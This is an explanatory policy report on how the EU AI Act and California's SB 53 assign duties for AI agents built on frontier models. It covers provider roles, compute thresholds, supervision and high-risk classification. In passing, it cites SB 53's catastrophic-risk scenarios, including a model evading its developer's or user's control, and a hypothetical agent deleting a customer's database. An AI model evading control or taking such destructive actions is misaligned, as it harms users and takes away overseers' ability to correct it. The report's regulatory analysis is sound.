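# How the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to AI agents built on frontier models

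## The two laws, and what changes when a model becomes an agent

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both regulate the companies behind the most powerful AI models. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as a general law on artificial intelligence, and one of its chapters covers large models that can do many kinds of work. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is much narrower and covers only the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from the very largest models.

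Both laws tie most duties of frontier model developers to the model itself, which the company trains, assesses for risks and releases. Increasingly, though, customers use AI agents, which combine a model with software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Neither law defines the term "AI agent". A developer that turns a released model into an agent has to work out how the rules about models apply to the new product.

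### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Everything the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed afterward. On its own, a model can write that it has booked a flight, but it can't book one.

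The scaffold is the software around the model that provides prompts, memory, tools and the loop that makes it act as an agent. If a user asks for a table of hotel prices in Lyon, the scaffold sends the model that request along with descriptions of the available tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives an instruction, such as a page to open. The scaffold opens the page, adds its contents to the model's input and calls the model again. The model then outputs its next instruction, and the cycle repeats until it reports that the job is done or the scaffold hits a limit on time or cost.

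A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold keeps notes in files and feeds the relevant ones back to the model as memory. The scaffold can also start more copies of the model as helper agents and give each one part of the work.

None of this changes the model's weights, but it can greatly change what the model can do. A model that can run code sees the error message when its program crashes, then rewrites the program and tries again. Given hours of computing time, it may make hundreds of attempts, where a chatbot gets one and cannot see whether the program crashed. Removing the person who approves each step adds no skill, but it can make mistakes more serious, since the model could delete a database where a chatbot would only have written a bad sentence. Specialists use the term "affordances" for what a model's setting allows it to do, through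 such things as tool access, computing power or a lack of human oversight.

European regulators accept the point, at least in principle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list expected tool use and expected context length (how much text the model can take in), along with architecture and number of parameters, among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar principle, that an assessment of a model should include the software around it and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. These are legal and policy judgements without measurements of how much a browser or an extra hour adds to a given model, so developers have to find that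 out by testing.

European Commission officials are more tentative about agents as such. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Commission's help site for the Act, describes their thinking as preliminary. It describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and then takes actions that may affect that environment.

A developer may also train the model a little more before an agent release, for instance so that it calls tools reliably. The customer then gets a new setting and slightly different weights together, so it can be hard to tell which one produced a new ability.

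### The AI Act

The Act has separate rules for products and for the models inside them. It calls a working product an AI system, which is usually a model plus components such as an interface, and the rules for a system depend mostly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, divides systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation. It places heavy requirements on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and light duties or none on most other systems.

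The rules for general-purpose AI models apply whatever product the model is used in. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. When the resulting system can also serve many purposes, it is a general-purpose AI system. An agent will usually contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

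Model duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model (or has it developed) and offers it in the EU under its own name. They apply even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU.

A provider's obligations depend largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Commission treats more than 10^23 operations as a sign that a language-generating model is general-purpose. Above 10^25, the law presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which makes it a model with systemic risk. Systemic risks are specific to such capabilities. They significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and they can spread widely through products built on the model.

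A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Officials say a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in such cases, so compute alone does not determine whether the model behind an agent is designated.

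Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these obligations lists what comes on top for models with systemic risk, open-source ones included:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
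- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that come from how people use the model;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Since developers plan how much computing power they will use in advance, the notice will often be due before training starts.

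The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all this. It can demand information, test a model itself, require changes or have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover risks up to €600 million.

### The Code of Practice and its legal weight

The Act contains only a few lines on how to assess systemic risk. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to adopting a written framework for managing systemic risks and to completing a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also send the AI Office a Model Report justifying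 their judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable. They must repeat the assessment after certain later changes.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. But this is weaker than a legal safe harbour, and Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its obligations. The benefits of signing are mostly procedural. The Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.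 A provider that doesn't sign has the same statutory duties and must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It can also expect more requests for information, including about changes it makes to a model after release.

In practice, signatories use the Code to decide what to do day to day. Like the Code, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, but officials will base enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

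### SB 53

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

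Neither threshold counts the computing power a finished model uses while it runs, so whether a model meets either one doesn't depend on whether it powers an agent that runs all day or a chatbot that answers in two seconds.

The law's central concept is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Apart from helping with a weapon, a model confined to a chat window could hardly do any of these things. The statute doesn't use the word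 "agent", but lawmakers plainly had something like one in mind.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. The law leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

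SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, a term that covers a short list of grave events, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report such risks.

SB 53's penalties are mild by European standards, at up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces this restraint to SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and that would have required a shutdown capability and annual outside audits. SB 53 requires neither, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Developers mainly risk penalties for failing to disclose or for breaking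 their own published promises.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Those rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the change. SB 53 took effect all at once on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

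| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | All duties on frontier developers |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Commission enforcement of the model duties, including fines; transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
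| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In the EU, model providers' duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. A provider that released a model in early 2026 already had to comply, but the Commission could not yet fine it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported shortly beforehand. It may not impose fines quickly, because the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice.

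The European Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its life, including after further training by its provider, so an older model keeps its 2027 deadline after such training. On this reading, a developer that builds an agent in late 2026 on its own model from early 2025 has until August 2027 to meet the model duties. The rules for AI systems apply from separate dates.

California's rules could change sooner than Europe's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Around the start of December the attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and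 manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

### One release, two agents

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has signed the Code. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk and three times California's threshold for a frontier model. After a full risk assessment, it releases the model in the EU and California in March 2026, when both laws already apply. It has submitted its Model Report to the AI Office and published its framework and transparency report on its website.

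In September 2026 the developer launches an agent built on the same model, after giving the model a little extra training. The agent can use a web browser, run code, start helper agents and work in sessions of up to eight hours. By this date the Commission can impose fines.

Meanwhile another firm, the downstream company, builds its own agent on the March model through the developer's API, which lets outside software send requests to the model and get answers back. The company does no training and never holds the weights, but it chooses the agent's tools and decides how much its customers supervise the agent.

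The developer can reasonably argue that little has changed and the March assessment still covers the September product. On the Commission's reading, the September model is still the March model, and signatories of the Code need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. A regulator could reply that this depends largely on what the testers did in March. If they gave the model a browser and code execution and let it run for hours, their results may carry over well. If they mostly asked it questions in a chat window, they learned rather little about a product that works unsupervised for a full working day, and perhaps less about the downstream company's agent, whose tools they may never have seen.

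## Telling model from system in an agent, and who answers for each

An agent falls under both the AI Act's model rules and its system rules, and two or three companies may have worked on it. To find out which rules govern the September agent, a developer or regulator first has to work out which parts are the model, which are the system, and which company provides each.

### The definitions

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after release. It works towards stated or unstated objectives and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

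In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that agents meet every part of this list. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that ask permission before each action and agents that never ask. Adaptiveness covers an agent that builds up a memory or changes its plan when a step fails. Influence on an environment covers tool calls, such as sending an email or editing a file.

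Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can perform, regardless of how its provider markets it. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. Training compute above 10^23 operations is only an indication of generality. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech, which would not count as general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a frontier model inside an agent that only books hotels is still a general-purpose model, because the model itself can do everything it could do before.

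Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system can be used directly or built into another system. The hotel agent has a single purpose, so it would be an ordinary AI system built on a general-purpose model. The September agent, which can browse, run code and start helpers for whatever job a customer gives it, is a general-purpose AI system.

The Act never defines "AI model" on its own, so it leaves open where a model ends. Recital 97 comes closest to setting a boundary, but it is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation and creates no duties. Under this recital, a model is not a system by itself but becomes part of one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, which could be as simple as a text box and a send button.

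An agent easily meets this threshold because its prompts, memory, tools and control loop are all additions to the model and so are part of the system. In the running example, the browser, code execution, helper agents and eight-hour sessions belong to the system. The extra training altered the weights, so it belongs to the model, and the developer changed both the model and the system in a single release.

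Recital 97 also states that the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply after a company builds the model into a system, so a developer can't avoid its model duties by selling only finished products.

### The Commission's view of agents

The European Commission relies on the same recital in its help-site answer on agents, where it treats an agent as a system because agents usually have some form of interface. Since people use the word "agent" for quite different things, the Commission says only that agents "typically" combine a model and a system, but it concludes that the existing definitions are "sufficient".

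These views remain preliminary, and a help-site answer carries less weight than the Commission's formal guidelines. The AI Office is still gathering expertise. One lot in a recent call for tenders on AI safety is for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

Some system-level duties apply to almost any agent. The Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and warns that a provider may need to design safeguards into an agent to comply with them. The transparency rules also apply to agents that deal with people or generate content. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to mark AI-generated content, but the September agent arrived too late to qualify. Agents that are high-risk systems face much heavier duties.

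For the model, the developer has the same duties as any provider of a model with systemic risk. According to the Commission, the developer's risk management must consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

### Tools and autonomy as evidence about the model

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and point (e) covers a model's autonomy and tool use.

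Designation matters for models below the threshold, so it adds nothing in the running example, where the model is already over it. Suppose a provider trains a smaller model with 6 × 10^24 operations and tunes it to work for hours with a browser and a code interpreter. If the Commission designated that model, the provider would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties from the day it learned of the decision. It could ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with objective, detailed and new reasons.

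New tools can also reopen a decision already made in a provider's favor. Suppose a provider trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and persuades the Commission that, despite the presumption, the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises providers to include expected tool use among the facts in such an argument. Under its guidelines, the provider must notify the Commission again if any fact on which the decision rested changes substantially. A provider that had described a chat model and then shipped it as an agent with a browser could well have to notify again, and the Commission could reverse its decision.

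This fits poorly with recital 97, which treats tools as part of the system, while Annex XIII uses them to classify the model. Using tools as evidence about the model is reasonable, because how well an agent uses a browser depends largely on what the model learned in training. It is harder to justify when the browser is part of another company's scaffold, since the model's provider might then face designation partly because of what its customers built. The Commission's answer on agents does not address that situation.

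### The developer's own agent

The simplest case is a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system on the market. That provider has the duties for both the model and the system, so the developer in the running example answers for the whole September product.

The Commission treats the September model as the same model as the March one, so the duties that began in March continue. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy to any data used in the extra training, and continue to assess and mitigate systemic risk. How much of the March assessment it has to redo depends on the Code, which has its own criteria for what counts as the same model.

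### Another company's agent

When a downstream company builds an agent through a developer's API, the developer remains the provider of the model, because offering a model through an API is one way of placing it on the market. The downstream company becomes the provider of a system once it puts the agent on the EU market. Its business customers, who use the agent under their own authority, are deployers and have their own, mostly lighter duties.

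The downstream company therefore has no model duties, even if its scaffold gives the model more new abilities than the developer's extra training did. It depends on the developer for information, which the developer must document for companies that build on the model. If the developer breaks the rules, the downstream company can lodge a complaint with the AI Office.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see some sense in this division, because a model provider can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than a hundred agent companies each adding their own filter. But they also argue that the provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular combination of scaffold, tools and working environment. The downstream company knows that combination but usually has less technical expertise. So the model provider can't complete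 risk management for an agent, and someone has to keep refining it after deployment.

If a developer supplies a model only outside the EU, but a customer builds an agent on it and sells the agent in the EU, the European Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the developer as its provider. The one exception is when the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, in which case the customer becomes the provider of the model. A small agent company that ignored such an exclusion could become responsible for the systemic risks of a frontier model it had never tested and whose weights it didn't hold.

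### A company that retrains the model

Suppose a third company licenses a copy of the March model's weights and trains the model further to work better with accounting software. The Act doesn't say when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission borrows an idea for its guidelines from general EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the guidelines, the company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

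Since that is hard to judge, the Commission adds an indicative test based on compute. The modifier counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the training compute of the original model. For the running example, the calculation is:

(3 × 10^26) ÷ 3 = 10^26 operations

By this test, the third company would become a provider of the model only if it used more than 10^26 operations to retrain it. That is ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch.

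If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a legal threshold in its place. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25, so the line falls to a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is thirty times lower. For other general-purpose models, the line is a third of 10^23. A company planning to use 10^25 operations would be well below the line if the developer disclosed its training compute and well above it if the developer refused and no estimate was possible, so it has good reason to ask before it starts training.

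The Commission chose a ratio because a given change takes more compute in a larger model. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A fixed compute threshold would therefore catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

For models with systemic risk, the compute count covers more than the final training run. It also includes compute used to generate training data, unless the data are public. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The total could grow quickly for a company that trains an agent by having it attempt the same tasks many times. Compute used only for testing doesn't count.

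If a company's modification reaches the threshold, the law presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission, then assess and mitigate the modified model's risks. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

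Many companies retrain models by sending training examples through the developer's API, without holding the weights. This makes it less clear who has modified the model. The Commission decides case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer, which keeps the weights on its servers, may be the one modifying the model, and the customer's training would be part of that model's lifecycle.

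The compute test has a weakness when applied to agents. Adding a scaffold takes no training compute, so a company can give a model a browser, a code interpreter and eight hours to run unsupervised without getting any closer to the compute threshold. A short training run aimed at tool use may also change an agent's behaviour more than its share of compute suggests. The broader standard, a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk, could in principle cover such a run, but it fits a scaffold poorly because a scaffold doesn't change the model.

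The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that a model's original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications this large will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the provider remains at least partly responsible for most of what customers do to a model.

### Who supervises the agent

The AI Office supervises the duties on general-purpose models, whoever builds the agent. Systems are usually supervised by the member states' market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU rules. Article 75 makes an exception when the model and the system come from the same source, and the 2026 Omnibus rewrote that exception.

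Under the old text, the AI Office monitored AI systems whose provider had also provided the model. It now has sole authority to supervise those systems and enforce the rules on them. The new text also covers cases where the model and system providers belong to the same undertaking, so a developer can't move its agent to a national regulator by launching it through a subsidiary. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, just before the September agent's release.

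| Agent | Provider of the model | Provider of the agent | Who supervises the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's September agent | Developer | Developer | AI Office |
| The downstream company's agent on the API | Developer | Downstream company | National authorities |
| Agent on a model retrained with less than a third of the original compute | Developer | Retraining company | National authorities |
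| Agent on a model retrained with more than a third | Retraining company, for the modified model | Retraining company | AI Office |

The last two rows are inferred from combining the Omnibus with the one-third test, which the Commission wrote a year earlier for a different purpose. If they are right, how much compute a company uses for retraining can also determine which regulator oversees it.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices; AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice; and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes these as areas for which the AI Office will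 no longer be responsible. The Omnibus strengthened the Office's remit in other areas and extended it to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the model.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same undertaking. If a hotel chain uses the September agent, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the hotel chain. A national authority that suspects the developer of an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

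The Omnibus also spells out the AI Office's powers over AI systems. The office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, inspect offices in the EU, question staff and seal records. It can make a company's promises binding. To force compliance with, for example, an inspection, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

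It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which are not involved in enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had proposed 100 people for the AI safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act. For comparison, Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of frontier models acting as agents, has about 30 staff. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

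The split between authorities could slow an investigation of the downstream company's agent. If that agent deleted a customer's records, the cause might lie in the model, in a tool or in the permissions the customer granted. The national authority would be responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model, and either might need evidence from a company the other supervises.

### Is the boundary clear enough for agents?

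Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, think the law rests on terms that nobody has defined properly. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which describe a model only by its relation to a system. Most of the regulatory definitions go back to the OECD's, and its successive versions made the ambiguity worse.

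Two of their cases show what can go wrong. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of the personal data used to train the model behind it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, which changed the product, but the data may have remained in the model. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed the app's makers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the content.

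Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. This definition is close to recital 97 but more precise, and it would make the September release easy to classify. It is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for an ability that appears only when a particular model is combined with a particular scaffold.

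Gardhouse and colleagues accept that agents fall within the Act but see a problem of "regulatory fit". They argue that the Act assumes a regulator can draw a line around a product, assess it at one point in time and assign its risks to a known set of companies. With agents, much of the risk comes from the surroundings. One of their examples is a shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run as an agent. By the second phase of the experiment, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but a test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the agent behaved at the newspaper.

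They also note that the Act's categories miss some companies. A firm that supplies a tool the agent relies on, such as a payment service, is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act mostly leaves that firm's relationship with the agent's provider to private contracts.

The Commission considers the definitions sufficient, and Nannini and colleagues make that case in more detail. They think lawmakers deliberately left "agent" undefined and wrote a technology-neutral definition so that they wouldn't have to amend it whenever designs changed. In their view, an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, each with its own provider. However, they found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026, apart from the preliminary help-site answer. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace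 can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

Both sides hold that the Act covers agents, so they disagree less than it first seems. The Commission is probably right on that point, since it is hard to describe a working agent that falls outside Article 3(1). The critics' strongest case is the downstream company's agent. Its mix of tools might let the March model carry out cyberattacks that it never managed in the developer's tests. The developer must assess systemic risk but may never have seen those tools. The downstream company has seen them, but it has no general duty to assess what the combination can do unless its agent is high-risk. Clearer definitions wouldn't change that. The developer could voluntarily narrow the gap through its API terms, for instance by requiring customers to disclose powerful tools.

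Gardhouse and colleagues suggest looking at laws like California's SB 53, which they describe as tying the heavier duties to the developer's characteristics instead of the technical product. That description is only partly right, because SB 53 also depends on how much compute went into the model. The law wouldn't cover the downstream company, which trains nothing and so is not a frontier developer, however capable its agent becomes. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such laws may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

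Nannini and colleagues advise companies that have to comply now to spend less time classifying the architecture and to make a full inventory of what the agent does, covering its external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They argue that most agents have similar designs, and that the rules that apply depend on the agent's field of work, the kind of actions it takes and whose rights are at stake. An agent that books hotel rooms and one that ranks job applicants could run on identical weights, but the Act would treat them very differently.

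## Deciding whether the agent is a high-risk system

The AI Act places heavier duties on high-risk systems than on any others it allows. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027, but many agents now in development will still be on sale then. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, which is hard to determine when the customer chooses that purpose after buying the agent.

### Two routes to high-risk status

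Article 6(1) covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it is sold.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 Omnibus narrowed this route. A system that only helps users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that explains an infusion pump's menus to nurses would probably not count as a safety component, but one that sets the dose would. The Omnibus also put machinery on a list of products to which most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply, so an agent that runs a factory press would fall mainly under machinery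 law.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed in each area count. For example, scoring someone's creditworthiness is listed, but detecting financial fraud is not. Software development, travel booking and general office work are not listed either.

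Developers rarely build a general-purpose agent as a safety component, so Annex III matters more for agents.

### What is an agent for?

Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition suits a program that scores exams, because the provider knows what it is for when writing the manual. With the September agent, the user states the purpose in a prompt after the sale and may state a different one an hour later.

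The Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse separately from a system's intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider such misuse, but it doesn't make a system high-risk. If ranking job applicants with the September agent counted only as misuse, the developer could avoid high-risk status by never mentioning hiring.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close that gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits on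 use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

If the developer's terms forbid using the agent for recruitment but a demo on its website shows the agent sorting CVs, the agent is high-risk on the Commission's reading. If the website, manual, contract and usage policy all rule out hiring and the other Annex III uses, it probably isn't. The general principles in the Commission's draft concern how the provider describes the system, not whether the software refuses such requests.

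The Commission doesn't consider a system high-risk merely because it could be put to a high-risk use. In the draft's example, a tool for evaluating tender offers isn't high-risk just because it could in theory assess a self-employed bidder.

Article 3(12) ties a system's intended purpose to what the provider specifies, so the Commission stretches it by inferring a purpose from what the provider left out. This is the better reading for policy, because otherwise providers could avoid the rules more easily by describing their systems vaguely. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court might disagree.

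Under this reading, a developer that excluded no uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements for every feasible Annex III use, from exam scoring to asylum claims. Few developers will attempt that, so most will probably exclude these uses in all their materials, and the duties will then fall on customers who ignore the exclusions.

The wording of the guidelines could still change. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission's help-site page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still listed the text as a draft in September. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have been published by early December.

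### Small tasks and linked agents

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall under Annex III because they don't materially influence decisions. A provider can use the exemption if its system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result;
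- prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but must document the decision and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

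An agent's developer might try to qualify for the exemption by splitting the work among helper agents, with one converting CVs to plain text, another comparing them with the job description, and a third drafting a shortlist. The conversion alone would be a narrow procedural task. But the European Commission treats linked systems, specifically including agentic ones, as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) interprets this rule as covering agents that only supply data to a decision-making system.

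One passage in the draft is too broad because it denies the exemption to any system that belongs to a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", whatever the larger system's purpose. Read literally, it would make a file converter in a hiring department high-risk just because an agent calls it. The Commission almost certainly meant the narrower rule in an earlier passage, which covers only linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose.

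### An employer filters job applications

An employer with 400 applications for one job gives the September agent access to the mailbox and asks for the best twenty candidates. Annex III lists analysing and filtering job applications. Ranking people by suitability is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply.

Having a recruiter read the shortlist before inviting anyone does not by itself keep the agent from being high-risk. In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change what a system is for, though it may help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory. The draft's high-risk examples include a ranking tool whose scores recruiters are free to override and a tool that searches social media and job boards for people who match set criteria. An agent with a browser could do that search from a single prompt.

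Who counts as the provider of the high-risk system depends on how the developer described the agent. If the developer sold it as an assistant for any office job without excluding any uses, the agent was already high-risk on the Commission's reading, and the developer is the provider. The employer is then a deployer and must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the agent at the workplace. The employer could still become the provider by substantially modifying the agent, perhaps by connecting it to a tool that the developer's assessment didn't cover.

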